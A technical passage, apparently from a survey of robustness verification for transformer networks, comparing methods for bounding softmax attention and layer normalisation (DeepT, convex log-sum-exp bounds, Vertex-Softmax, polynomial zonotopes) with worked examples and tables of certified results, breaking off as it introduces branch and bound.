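aⱼ = 1/(1 + Σ exp(sₖ − sⱼ)), where the sum runs over all k other than j.

This form needs no product. In the small case, each exponential of a difference lies between ½ and 2, so the denominator lies between 2 and 5 and the weight between 0.2 and 0.5, which is the exact range. Subtracting two scores also cancels any noise terms that have equal coefficients in both, before the exponential is applied.

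DeepT then imposes the condition that the weights sum to one, which the method of Shi and colleagues does not. In a zonotope, the condition becomes a linear equation between noise terms. For example, suppose a row has two weights:

a₁ = 0.5 + 0.2e₁ + 0.1e₂ and a₂ = 0.5 − 0.2e₁ + 0.1e₃.

The expressions for a₁ and a₂ sum to 1 + 0.1(e₂ + e₃), which can range from 0.8 to 1.2. Requiring the sum to be 1 gives e₃ = −e₂, and substituting this makes a₂ equal to 1 − a₁. With more noise terms, the verifier can use the equation to eliminate one of them or to narrow their ranges. The result remains sound because the true weights always sum to 1, so the verifier removes only points the network cannot reach.

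In the small example, requiring the weights to sum to 1 raises the lower bound from 1.0 to 1.1, reached at weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If 10 is added to every coefficient, the bound is 11.1 with this condition and 7.0 without it, so a constant shared by all the coefficients no longer loosens the bound.

The bound is still too low, because no scores produce those three weights together. The first weight is 0.5 only when the first exponential is 2 and the others are 1, and the other two weights are then 0.25 each. The third weight is 0.2 only when the first two exponentials are 2 and the third is 1, and the first weight is then 0.4.

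### Curved bounds on each weight

Straight lines fit softmax poorly on a wide interval. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, by Wei and colleagues, replaces them with a convex curve that bounds each weight from below and a concave curve that bounds it from above. A convex solver can use these bounds directly.

Take the weight a₁ and write q = 1 + Σ exp(sₖ − s₁) for its denominator, so that a₁ = 1/q. Let p_min and p_max be the lowest and highest values that the weight can take given the intervals. The exponential-reciprocal bounds follow the same decomposition as DeepT but replace a function by a line only where its curvature has the wrong sign:

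1/q̂ ≤ a₁ ≤ p_max + p_min − p_max p_min q.

Here q̂ is the denominator with each exponential replaced by its chord. The lower bound is convex because it is the reciprocal of a linear function, q̂. The upper bound is the chord of the reciprocal, evaluated at the true q. It is concave because q is a sum of exponentials, which is convex, and appears in the bound with a minus sign.

The second pair of bounds uses the logarithm, log a₁ = −log q. The function log q, called log-sum-exp, is convex in the scores, so −log q is concave. To get an upper bound on a₁, the verifier draws the chord of the exponential function between log p_min and log p_max and evaluates it at −log q. For a lower bound with more than two scores, it can divide exp(s₁) by the sum of the chords of all the exponentials. With two scores, it can get a tighter lower bound by replacing −log q with its own chord and then exponentiating.

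For two scores whose difference s₂ − s₁ runs from −2 to 2, the formulas give the following bounds at a difference of zero, where the true weight is 0.5.

| Bounds | Lower | Upper | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.206 | 0.912 | 0.706 |
| Exponential-reciprocal | 0.210 | 0.790 | 0.580 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.324 | 0.665 | 0.341 |

The linear bounds in the table combine the better choices of Shi and colleagues with those of DeepT. The upper bound still exceeds 0.881, the largest possible weight in the interval, so a constant bound would be tighter at this point.

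Wei and colleagues prove that the exponential-reciprocal bounds are always at least as tight as the linear ones, and that the log-sum-exp upper bound is at least as tight as the exponential-reciprocal one. They prove that the log-sum-exp lower bound is also at least as tight as its exponential-reciprocal counterpart, but only for two scores. With more scores the order can reverse, though their numerical tests suggest that this is rare. In some of those tests, the log-sum-exp lower bound's average gap was at most a third of the exponential-reciprocal one's. The log-sum-exp upper bound's gap was roughly half that of the exponential-reciprocal one.

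CROWN can use tangent planes to these curves, as it can with the quadratic bounds on products. These planes still bound each weight separately. A convex solver can add the constraint that the weights sum to one, but CROWN has no direct way to use it.

### One plane for the whole function

*GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen et al., 2024) keeps linear bounds but derives them for the whole softmax function in one step. This is meant to avoid the errors that build up when a method splits softmax into simpler operations and bounds each one using the loosened result of the last.

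The first weight rises with its own score and falls with every other score. It is therefore lowest at the corner of the score box where s₁ is at its minimum and the other scores are at their maximum, and the lower plane touches the function there. For each score, the method computes the function's slope at the corner and its average slope along the edge of the box that leaves the corner in that score's direction. The plane uses the smaller of the two. The upper plane starts from the opposite corner in the same way. This takes two slope choices per score, whereas dividing every score's range into convex, concave and mixed cases would need up to 3ⁿ cases for n scores.

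The formulas as printed are not sound. For a counterexample with two scores, let s₁ lie between 1 and 2 and s₂ between 0 and 1.

- At the lowest corner, s₁ = s₂ = 1 and the first weight is 0.5.
- Raising s₁ to 2 alone increases the weight by 0.231, and lowering s₂ to 0 alone does the same. Both average slopes are below the slope at the corner, 0.25, so the plane uses them.
- With both changes the plane has height 0.5 + 0.231 + 0.231 = 0.962, but the true weight is 0.881.

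The supposed lower bound is therefore above the function. The proof in effect assumes that changing several scores together raises the weight by at least the sum of the separate increases. A function that increases in every variable need not do this, and softmax flattens out as a weight approaches one. The upper plane can also fall below the function. With three scores between 0 and 1, its height is 0.089 at a corner where the weight is 0.155.

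On SST, Zhang, Shen and colleagues report average radii up to 1.09 times those of Shi and colleagues' mixed scheme for three layers, and 1.16 to 1.38 times for six. On Yelp, the ratios are 1.13 to 1.33 for three layers and 1.45 to 2.91 for six, with similar running times. Their abstract gives a maximum of 3.24, which does not appear in their tables. A zonotope version, compared with DeepT on Yelp, produced slightly larger radii at three layers, smaller ones in two of three norms at six, and 2.3 to 3.1 times larger ones at twelve.

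Some of these gains may come from invalid bounds. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi note that the original code is not publicly available, so outsiders cannot check whether it used the printed formulas. A tangent to one of Wei and colleagues' curves is a sound alternative for bounding softmax with a single plane.

### The exact minimum over a score box

All these methods bound the weights first and only then combine them with the coefficients from later layers. In a backward pass, however, the verifier already knows the coefficients when it reaches softmax. It needs only one number for the row: the minimum of

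c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + c_K a_K

over the score box, in which each score has its own interval. *Vertex-Softmax*, by Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, solves this problem exactly.

Let yⱼ = exp(sⱼ), with lowest value Lⱼ and highest value Uⱼ. The objective becomes a ratio of two linear functions:

R(y) = Σ cⱼyⱼ / Σ yⱼ.

The ratio reaches its minimum over the box at at least one corner. If every y except yᵢ is fixed, the ratio has the form (cᵢyᵢ + A)/(yᵢ + D), where A and D are constants and D is positive. Its derivative is (cᵢD − A)/(yᵢ + D)². The numerator does not contain yᵢ, so the ratio increases, decreases or stays constant over the whole interval. We can therefore move yᵢ to one end of its interval without increasing the ratio. Doing this for each score in turn, starting from any minimum, leads to a corner with the same value.

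A box with K scores has 2^K corners, or about 4.3 billion for 32 scores, but sorting the coefficients leaves only K + 1 candidates for the minimum of R(y). R(y) is a weighted average of the coefficients, so it falls when a coefficient below the average gets more weight and rises when one above the average does. At the minimum, the exponentials with coefficients below the average should therefore be as large as possible, and those with coefficients above it as small as possible. The candidates are the K + 1 ways to split the sorted list into these two groups.

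To prove this, let ρ be the minimum of R(y). Since R(y) is at least ρ everywhere, Σ (cⱼ − ρ)yⱼ is at least zero everywhere, and it equals zero at the minimum. The y that minimizes R(y) therefore also minimizes this linear function, which can be minimized separately for each score. The solution is Uⱼ where cⱼ is less than ρ and Lⱼ where cⱼ is greater, and any value gives the same result where they are equal. Although ρ is unknown in advance, sorting the coefficients in ascending order puts the upper ends first and the lower ends after them. Only the position of the switch is then unknown, and it has K + 1 possibilities.

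The algorithm follows directly:

1. Sort the coefficients from lowest to highest, and reorder the score intervals to match.
2. Subtract the largest upper score bound from all the score bounds and exponentiate them. The subtraction prevents overflow and leaves every ratio unchanged.
3. Compute running sums of Uⱼ and cⱼUⱼ from the left, and of Lⱼ and cⱼLⱼ from the right.
4. For each m from 0 to K, combine the sums into the ratio with upper ends for the first m scores and lower ends for the rest.
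5. Return the lowest ratio.

Sorting takes the most time, so the total time grows as K log K. To get an upper bound, the verifier negates the coefficients, runs the algorithm and negates the result. The small case has four candidates.

| Scores at their upper end | Exponentials | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 5/3 = 1.67 |
| First | 2, 1, 1 | 5/4 = 1.25 |
| First two | 2, 2, 1 | 6/5 = 1.20 |
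| All | 2, 2, 2 | 10/6 = 1.67 |

The minimum is 1.2. The coefficients 0 and 1 lie below it and 4 lies above it, as the argument requires.

A short theorem shows that no method can compute a higher valid lower bound than Vertex-Softmax from the coefficients and score intervals alone. A method that uses only these inputs must return a bound that holds at every point in the box, so its bound cannot exceed the exact minimum, which Vertex-Softmax returns. This is true for every individual set of coefficients and intervals, not just in the worst case. Other software can therefore be tested against Vertex-Softmax, since a softmax lower bound that uses only these inputs and is higher by more than rounding error must be wrong.

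The next table compares the approaches on the small case and on the version with 10 added to every coefficient. The log-sum-exp row gives the minimum over the box of the sum of Wei and colleagues' lower curves, without requiring the weights to sum to one.

| Information about the weights | Coefficients 0, 1, 4 | Coefficients 10, 11, 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals from numerator times reciprocal | 0.83 | 5.83 |
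| Exact interval for each weight | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| Exact intervals, summing to one | 1.1 | 11.1 |
| Log-sum-exp lower curves | 1.196 | 10.88 |
| Vertex-Softmax | 1.2 | 11.2 |

The curves are nearly exact for the original coefficients but lose 0.32 when the common part is added. Exact intervals with the sum condition lose 0.1 in both columns.

### From one row to a certificate

A full verifier also needs score intervals and coefficients. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi build one around the algorithm, called Vertex-CROWN. It gets the score intervals from CROWN, using planes to bound the query-key products. A backward pass from the margin gives the coefficients, which are each position's contribution to the result and depend on its value vector. If the value vectors are uncertain, the verifier replaces each contribution with its lowest possible value, which is sound because attention weights are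 never negative. It then solves one minimization problem per row and head, and adds the minima to a lower bound on everything that bypasses attention.

This procedure discards several relationships that CROWN partly keeps.

Scores in one row share a query, so they often rise and fall together. If the three scores in the small case were always equal, each weight would stay at one third and the total at 1.67, but the score box would still allow a total of 1.2.

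Scores and values also depend on the same input. For example, a position's contribution before weighting might range from −1 to 1, and its weight from 0.2 to 0.5. If the contribution is −1 only when the weight is 0.2, their product at that input is −0.2, but Vertex-CROWN has to allow for −0.5.

The verifier also minimizes each row separately, although the worst cases for different rows may occur at different inputs. The result for each row is a plain number, so errors in attention can no longer cancel against the residual connection, as they still can with CROWN's linear functions.

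Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi measured some of these losses on very small networks, using a dense grid of inputs to estimate the true minimum. With a single attention row, solving softmax exactly improved the bound by 0.048 over the log-sum-exp curves. The remaining gap was 0.205, of which 0.157 came from the values and 0.048 from treating the scores as independent. With two rows and a residual connection, the improvement was 0.168 and the remaining gap was 0.379. In a separate test, a ReLU part after attention left a gap of 0.625. Softmax, which can be solved exactly, was therefore not the largest source of error in these networks.

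For networks with further layers after attention, they therefore compute both the CROWN bound and the Vertex-CROWN bound for each competing class and keep the higher one. Which bound is higher depends on the size of the perturbation. On a Fashion-MNIST model with a change of up to 0.01 per pixel, the combined bound was higher than CROWN's for only 31 per cent of the correctly classified images tested. At 0.02 it was higher for 99.7 per cent. CROWN's linear bounds on softmax are very loose when the score intervals are wide, but the exact solver can improve on them only slightly when the intervals are narrow.

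### Results on image models

The first tests used generated score boxes. At ε = 0.02, Vertex-Softmax produced a higher average bound than the log-sum-exp curves for every row length from 4 to 128, and ran 3 to 24 times faster. But both methods certified only a small share of cases. With four scores, Vertex-Softmax certified 18.0 per cent and the log-sum-exp curves 12.8 per cent. With sixteen, Vertex-Softmax certified 0.7 per cent and the curves none, and neither method certified any cases with 32 or more. A reimplementation of GaLileo's relaxation certified 16.5 per cent with four scores and 0.2 per cent with sixteen.

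The gains were much larger on trained models that classify MNIST digits from image patches with attention and a linear classifier. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified test images that each verifier certified. The binary models distinguish zeros from ones.

| Model | ε | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 73.8 | 91.6 |
| Binary, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3 | 77.8 |
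| Binary, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2 | 26.0 |
| Binary, 49 tokens | 0.02 | 84.0 | 97.2 |
| Binary, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5 | 92.5 |
| Ten classes, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3 | 12.9 |
| Ten classes, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The gain from 20.3 to 77.8 per cent is the most striking, but it depends on an easy task and a perturbation size at which CROWN has just begun to fail. Resampling the three training runs used for this result gave gains between 39 and 67 percentage points. With all ten digits, both methods certify almost no images at the same perturbation size.

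Adding a residual connection and a ReLU part reduces the gain further. The next table shows the combined method's results on such blocks, as percentages of all test images. Misclassified images count as uncertified, so no rate can exceed the model's accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | ε | CROWN | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, width 32 | 70.8 | 0.01 | 45.6 | 48.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, width 32 | 70.8 | 0.02 | 5.6 | 14.0 |
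| Fashion-MNIST, width 32 | 70.8 | 0.03 | 0.0 | 5.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, width 16 | 67.2 | 0.02 | 9.6 | 25.2 |
| CIFAR-10 in grey | 34.6 | 0.005 | 12.6 | 15.0 |
| CIFAR-10 in grey | 34.6 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

For the larger Fashion-MNIST model at ε = 0.02, CROWN alone certified 28 of 500 images and Vertex-CROWN alone certified 70. The combined method also certified 70, so adding CROWN gave no improvement at that model size.

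The exact solver takes almost no time. On a comparable MNIST block, CROWN took 0.11 seconds per image and the combined method took 1.13 seconds. The sorting and running sums took about 0.0002 seconds of this, and nearly all the rest was spent bounding the scores, the values and the layers after attention.

How the results compare with those of stronger verifiers depends on the model. The table gives the percentage of cases certified on selected small attention blocks. Branch and bound, which splits an unproved case into smaller ones, ran for up to 600 seconds per case.

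| Block | ε | CROWN | Alpha-CROWN | Vertex-CROWN | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens, width 16 | 0.03 | – | 74.2 | 74.2 | – |
| 4 tokens, width 16 | 0.05 | 12.5 | 50.0 | 62.5 | 50.0 |
| 4 tokens, width 32 | 0.03 | 8.3 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 29.2 |
| 6 tokens, width 16 | 0.03 | – | 58.3 | 59.1 | – |
| With residual connection | 0.03 | 31.3 | 41.0 | 33.7 | – |
| With residual connection | 0.05 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 16.3 | – |

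The two comparisons with branch and bound cover 24 cases each, so the gap between 62.5 and 50.0 per cent is only three cases. Cases that ran out of time or memory count as failures for branch and bound, and higher limits might let it resolve some of them. The advantage in speed is clearer, as Vertex-CROWN took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per case, alpha-CROWN 1.5 to 3.7 seconds, and branch and bound 268 to 395 seconds on average.

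With a residual connection and ε = 0.03, alpha-CROWN certified more cases than Vertex-CROWN, probably because its tuned slopes preserve relationships that the score box discards. Because Vertex-CROWN is so fast, a verifier can run it first and use alpha-CROWN on the remaining cases.

All the models in these tests have a single attention block and no layer normalisation. In a deeper transformer, the score intervals in later layers would be wider. Wider intervals would give the exact solver more softmax error to remove, but the score box would also describe the possible scores less accurately. No experiment so far shows which effect is larger.

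### Keeping correlations with polynomial zonotopes

A tighter bound than Vertex-Softmax has to use information that the score box lacks. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes a method that keeps some of this information by propagating whole sets through softmax. The paper is mainly about feedback control, where a verifier must bound every state that a controlled system can reach.

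Unlike an ordinary zonotope, a polynomial zonotope can also store powers and products of noise terms. It can therefore keep a product such as e₁e₂ as it is, whereas DeepT must add a new independent noise term for it. The method still has to limit the degree and number of terms, so it merges some of them as it goes.

For three scores, the softmax calculation has three stages. To find a₁, the verifier first computes the differences d₂ = s₂ − s₁ and d₃ = s₃ − s₁, which are exact. It then uses

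log(exp(d₂) + exp(d₃)) = d₂ + softplus(d₃ − d₂), where softplus(z) = log(1 + exp(z)).

Finally, it applies the sigmoid function to the negative of this result, which gives a₁. Softplus and the sigmoid each have one input, so the verifier replaces each with a polynomial plus a proven bound on the error. It uses Chebyshev polynomials because they keep the largest error over the interval small, whereas a Taylor polynomial is most accurate near one point.

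Xie and Alanwar avoid the exponential-reciprocal method because the computed range of the denominator can include zero when the scores vary widely, which leaves the reciprocal without a finite bound. Shi and colleagues prevent this by restricting their tangents. Wei and colleagues had already used log-sum-exp to bound softmax, but with separate curves for each weight. In Xie and Alanwar's method, all the weights share noise terms with each other and with the input, so the verifier can cancel the shared terms when it subtracts one weight from another. It could combine the weights with value vectors in the same way.

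The measured benefit is modest so far. In one test, the scores were centred at 1.5, 0 and −1, and each could move independently by up to the same amount. The first weight stays the largest for movements up to 0.75. Interval arithmetic proved this up to 0.456, and a degree-1 Chebyshev version up to 0.614. Degree 2 reached 0.654, but degrees 4 and 8 fell to 0.622 and 0.613 because the set representation had to discard higher-order terms. A verifier could obtain 0.75 for this property by comparing the scores directly, so the test measures only the error of the softmax calculation.

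The output sets differed more. In a prototype with three scores, the degree-1 set had 6.3 times the area of the true set of weights, and the degree-8 Chebyshev set had 1.3 times the area. But the prototype used measured errors rather than proven error bounds, so these sets are not certified.

Xie and Alanwar did not test the method on attention. For a row of 32 attention scores, the same construction would need a chain of 30 softplus functions for each attention weight, and each function would add an error term.

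According to the paper's section on softmax, no sound set-level treatment existed before. This is wrong, because DeepT passed zonotopes, which are sets, through softmax in 2021. The abstract and the survey of related work claim only that the paper's treatment is the first polynomial one, to the authors' knowledge, and they cite DeepT and Shi et al. as earlier sound methods with linear relaxations. This narrower claim is consistent with the earlier work.

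## Bounding layer normalisation and RMS normalisation

Softmax and normalisation are the two places where a transformer divides by a number that depends on the input. Normalisation usually occurs twice per layer, and its division loosens the bounds so much that several of the results described so far come from models without that division.

### The operation and its steps

Let x be one row of the matrix inside an encoder, with d coordinates, mean μ and variance s² = (1/d) Σ (xᵢ − μ)². Layer normalisation computes

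yᵢ = γᵢ(xᵢ − μ)/√(s² + η) + βᵢ.

The gains γᵢ and biases βᵢ are fixed after training. The smoothing constant η, often 10⁻⁵, prevents division by zero. RMS normalisation omits the mean and the bias:

yᵢ = γᵢxᵢ/√(m² + η), where m² = (1/d) Σ xᵢ².

Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, note its use in recent large language and vision models.

Batch normalisation, common in image networks, has a similar formula but costs a verifier nothing. During training it uses the mean and variance of the current batch of examples. At test time it uses stored values, so it is a fixed affine map that the verifier can merge with a neighbouring layer. Layer normalisation recomputes its statistics for every input, so a verifier has to bound them. Shi and colleagues break the calculation into simpler operations:

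1. Subtract the mean. This is linear, so backward substitution is exact.
2. Square each deviation.
3. Average the squares and add η, which is exact.
4. Take the square root.
5. Take the reciprocal.
6. Multiply each deviation by the reciprocal, using the product planes.
7. Apply the gain and bias, which is exact.

Steps 2, 4 and 5 use the chord and tangent bounds described earlier. RMS normalisation skips step 1 and the bias. For both types of normalisation, a verifier could merge steps 4 and 5, because 1/√v is a convex function of one variable and can be bounded with only one chord and one tangent.

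Plain interval bounds can be loose even in step 1. LeanCert's *Transformer Components*, which documents a library of interval bounds in the proof-checking language Lean, gives an example where x and its mean both lie between 0.9 and 1.1. Interval subtraction then bounds their difference between −0.2 and 0.2, although the true difference is zero if all coordinates are equal.

### When the variance can reach zero

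The main difficulty in bounding layer normalisation appears with just two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. Let t = (x₁ − x₂)/2. The deviations from the mean are t and −t, and the standard deviation is |t|. Without a smoothing constant or trained rescaling, the output is (1, −1) when x₁ is larger and (−1, 1) when x₂ is larger, so it jumps where the inputs are equal.

With η = 10⁻⁵, the first output is t/√(t² + 10⁻⁵), and the jump becomes a steep slope from −0.95 at t = −0.01 to 0.95 at t = 0.01. The table compares the true range of the first output with the range from interval arithmetic when each coordinate moves independently, starting from x = (1.2, 1.0). The interval calculation begins with the exact range of t, so all the looseness in the bounds comes from the later steps.

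| Largest movement per coordinate | Range of t | True range of the output | Range from intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 to 0.11 | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.82 to 1.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.998 to 1.000 | 0.33 to 2.99 |
| 0.12 | −0.02 to 0.22 | −0.99 to 1.00 | −6.3 to 69.6 |

In the last row, the output really can change sign, so some of the width reflects fragility. But the output cannot reach 69.6, which comes from multiplying the largest deviation, 0.22, by the largest possible reciprocal in step 5, 1/√η = 316. The reciprocal is that large only when the variance is zero, which requires the deviation to be zero too.

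Linear bounds keep some of the dependence between the deviation and the variance, but the square in step 2 limits how much. Shi and colleagues require the square's linear lower bound to stay nonnegative, so that the square root in step 4 is defined. If a deviation's range crosses zero, the only tangent that meets this condition is the horizontal line at zero.

The same condition can also lose precision when the range does not cross zero. Suppose that a deviation lies between l and u, both positive. The tangent point must then be at most 2l. If u is at least 3l, the midpoint of the interval is no smaller than 2l, so the verifier has to use the tangent at 2l. That tangent has height zero at l, where the square is l². In the middle row of the table, its lowest value is therefore 0 instead of 0.0025. Squaring the ends of the interval separately gives the correct minimum. (The appendix by Shi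 and colleagues prints the larger of the midpoint and 2l as the tangent point, but the condition it derives requires the smaller.)

RMS normalisation can be much easier to bound, because its denominator approaches zero only when the whole row does. For the same starting point, with each coordinate moving by up to 0.12, interval arithmetic bounds the first output between 0.88 and 1.34, while its true range is 0.98 to 1.18. The advantage comes from the offset of about 1 in both coordinates, which layer normalisation subtracts. Rows whose mean is close to zero don't have this advantage.

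### Variance in many dimensions

A row of 256 coordinates has zero variance only if all 256 are equal, so a small perturbation will rarely bring the true variance close to zero. The verifier's lower bound on the variance can fall much faster, because giving each coordinate its own interval allows all of them to approach the mean at once.

Suppose the deviations roughly follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the row can move within a 2-norm ball of radius r. Any single deviation can then change by almost r. If the verifier gives each deviation its own interval, the lowest variance is the average of max(|tᵢ| − r, 0)², where tᵢ is the original deviation.

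In the ball, however, the deviations cannot all change by r at once. The standard deviation is the length of the deviation vector divided by √d. A movement of length r shortens that vector by at most r, so the standard deviation is at least 1 − r/16. The table compares the two calculations and applies each to a coordinate whose deviation starts at 1.

| r | Lowest standard deviation, separate intervals | Lowest standard deviation, whole ball | Highest normalised value, separate intervals | Highest normalised value, whole ball |
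|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.94 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 27.9 | 3.4 |

The ball calculation suits a normalisation directly after the embeddings, where the region is still exactly a ball. By the second layer, attention and the feed-forward network have distorted the ball, so the verifier would need another way to bound how far the coordinates move together.

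### Removing the division

Shi and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing layer normalisation with yᵢ = γᵢ(xᵢ − μ) + βᵢ, which is affine, and training their transformers in that form. For comparison, they trained models with standard normalisation and with none. The table gives the average certified 2-norm radius for one perturbed word and the average distance to the nearest word that flips the prediction.

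| Model | Normalisation | Accuracy (%) | Certified radius | Nearest flipping word | Radius as a share of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | Standard | 91.7 | 0.019 | 15.384 | 0.13% |
| Yelp, 1 layer | No division | 91.5 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| Yelp, 1 layer | None | 91.4 | 0.447 | 0.905 | 49% |
| Yelp, 2 layers | Standard | 92.0 | 0.002 | 15.507 | 0.016% |
| Yelp, 2 layers | No division | 91.5 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
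| Yelp, 2 layers | None | 91.5 | 0.154 | 1.042 | 15% |
| SST, 1 layer | Standard | 83.0 | 0.013 | 15.630 | 0.082% |
| SST, 1 layer | No division | 83.2 | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% |
| SST, 1 layer | None | 83.0 | 0.447 | 0.628 | 71% |
| SST, 2 layers | Standard | 82.5 | 0.003 | 15.649 | 0.017% |
| SST, 2 layers | No division | 83.5 | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% |
| SST, 2 layers | None | 83.5 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 50% |

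Removing the division increases the radius 25-fold on the one-layer Yelp model and roughly 100-fold on the two-layer SST model. Removing the rest of the normalisation as well makes little difference, so the division accounts for nearly all of the reduction in radius.

The radii alone understate that loss, because the models use embeddings on different scales. The standard models normalise directly after the embedding layer, so doubling all their embeddings would leave the predictions almost unchanged but double the distances between words and the certified radius. This is probably why the nearest word that flips the prediction is about 15 units away in the standard models and about one unit away in the others. The last column corrects for scale, and by that measure removing the division improves the result by a factor of about 400 to 3,000.

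The change lowered accuracy on Yelp by 0.2 and 0.5 percentage points. It raised accuracy on SST by 0.2 and 1.0 points, but one point there is only 18 of the 1,821 test sentences. Accuracy might fall more in deeper models. Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, describe layer normalisation as a standard way to stabilise training, which becomes harder as depth increases. The BuFFeT models of Liu and colleagues are some evidence against a large loss of accuracy at moderate depth. The six-layer BuFFeT encoders also omit the variance, and they reach 83.1 per cent on SST and 91.4 per cent on Yelp, about the same as the one-layer encoders.

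Applying this remedy to a finished standard model changes what the model computes, so the developer has to train a new model, and the certificate covers only that one. BuFFeT's 2026 certificates for its eight standard encoders therefore do not cover transformers with ordinary layer normalisation. Liu and colleagues do not specify the normalisation for the two TinyBERT models. *STR-Cert* (2024), which certifies text-recognition models including vision transformers, also normalises by subtracting only the mean.

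### Bounds that hold for every input

The division also has a useful effect, since it limits the size of the output whatever the input. Write zᵢ for the normalised coordinate before the gain and bias. For layer normalisation, the zᵢ sum to zero, and their squares sum to

d · s²/(s² + η),

an identity that *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs* (2026) states explicitly. Without the smoothing constant the sum is exactly d, so z lies on a sphere of radius √d. The gains stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid and the biases shift its centre. With smoothing, the output lies just inside. If the variance is at least 0.01 and η = 10⁻⁵, z has at least 99.9 per cent of the maximum length. RMS normalisation has the same upper limit on length, as *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) shows in order to prove that a model's final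 output is bounded.

A limit on each coordinate follows in two steps. Suppose that one coordinate equals a. The other d − 1 coordinates must sum to −a, and their squares are smallest when they are all equal, which gives a total of a²/(d − 1). All the squares together cannot exceed d, so

a² + a²/(d − 1) ≤ d, and therefore |a| ≤ √(d − 1).

Without smoothing, a row reaches this limit when all coordinates but one are equal. With two coordinates the limit is 1, as in the first example. RMS normalisation has no zero-sum condition, so its limit is √d, which a row reaches when only one coordinate is nonzero.

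These limits need no propagation, and a verifier can intersect them with the bounds it already has. In the two-coordinate table, the limit of 1 replaces upper bounds of 1.22, 2.99 and 69.6. In higher dimensions, the limit helps only when the propagated bounds are very loose. If a deviation can be as large as T and the standard deviation as small as σ, interval division gives a bound of T/σ, which is greater than the universal limit when σ is less than T/√(d − 1). For T = 3 and d = 256, that threshold is 0.19. In the table for 256 dimensions, the limit of 15.97 would improve on the bound of 27.9 but not on the bound of 5.2.

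Such a wide interval on every coordinate is still a weak description of the output. At most one coordinate can be near 16, but separate intervals let all 256 be there at once. A backward pass can use the whole ellipsoid instead. Let cᵢ be the coefficients that later layers put on yᵢ, and let wᵢ = cᵢγᵢ, with mean w̄. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Σ cᵢyᵢ ≥ Σ cᵢβᵢ − √d · √(Σ (wᵢ − w̄)²).

For 256 coefficients, half of them 1 and half −1, with unit gains and no biases, this lower bound is −256, while separate coordinate limits give −4,088. Both are constants, so the verifier should also compute the propagated bound and use it if it is higher, as with Vertex-CROWN.

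Limits on the size of normalised outputs also matter for the layers that follow. *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention* finds that attention's local sensitivity is directly related to the norm of its input. Castin and colleagues bound that sensitivity for n words by √n times a constant that depends on the largest input norm. Normalisation makes this norm depend only on its trained parameters, so the bound holds for any sentence of that length.

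Which values are limited depends on where the model normalises. Post-normalisation, the original design, comes after each residual addition, so it limits everything passed to the next step. Pre-normalisation, now more common, limits only the inputs to attention and the feed-forward part, so the sums on the residual path can keep growing. Some recent models, including Gemma 3, normalise both the input and the output of each part. Kan and colleagues prove that the average absolute value in such a network grows at most linearly with depth. Their corresponding bound for pre-normalisation grows exponentially with depth, even when training penalises large weights.

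### Certifying models that keep the division

A zonotope verifier such as DeepT can follow the same seven steps, but the squares need care. In the two-coordinate example with a movement of 0.12, t = 0.1 + 0.12e, where e lies between −1 and 1. Its square is 0.01 + 0.024e + 0.0144e². Replacing e² by its range from 0 to 1 gives

0.0172 + 0.024e + 0.0072e′,

where e′ is a new noise term. The lowest value of this expression is −0.014, although a square cannot be negative. The verifier can keep the expression but restrict its range to nonnegative numbers before bounding the square root.

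The final products add many more noise terms. With 32 words and 256 numbers per word, one normalisation has 8,192 of these products, compared with 1,024 attention scores in one head. Bonaert and colleagues report a 28-fold gain in radius for DeepT over another verifier, but this does not measure how much the division itself reduces the radius.

Few results from 2025 and 2026 address standard layer normalisation directly. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* is an exception. It uses the √(d − 1) limit to bound attention patterns in a small BERT and in GPT-2, although its results beyond the first layer rely on the sampled error estimate described earlier. There seem to be no published certified radii for RMS normalisation. An existing model can be certified by combining propagated bounds with the limits above, but the only measured radii here for standard layer normalisation come from Shi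 and colleagues, and they are at most 0.13 per cent of the distance to the nearest flipping word. If retraining is possible, the division can be dropped or replaced with a piecewise-linear substitute.

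## When relaxation is not enough: branch and bound, exact solvers and piecewise-linear transformers

Tuning a relaxation stops helping at some point. In the earlier example with x = 1 + w and y = 1 − 2w, no upper plane gives a bound on xy below 3, although the product never exceeds 1.125. A verifier can then divide the problem into smaller cases, where the planes fit more closely, or the developer can change the model so that an exact solver can handle it.

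### Why splitting suits ReLU

Branch and bound keeps dividing unproved cases in two. The property holds if every case ends with a positive bound.

For a ReLU, the place to split is zero, because the unit is linear on each side and no longer needs a relaxation. Take the earlier two-neuron network, with z₁ = 4x + 3, z₂ = 2x, m = h₁ − h₂ + 1.5 and x between −1 and 1. The slope α = ¼ gave a lower bound of 1.25 on the margin, while the true minimum is 1.5. Splitting the second unit at z₂ = 0 gives two cases:

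- If z₂ ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0. Since h₁ is at least 0, the margin is at least 1.5.
- If z₂ ≥ 0, then h₂ = 2x. With the lower line h₁ ≥ 4x + 3, the margin is at least 2x + 4.5.

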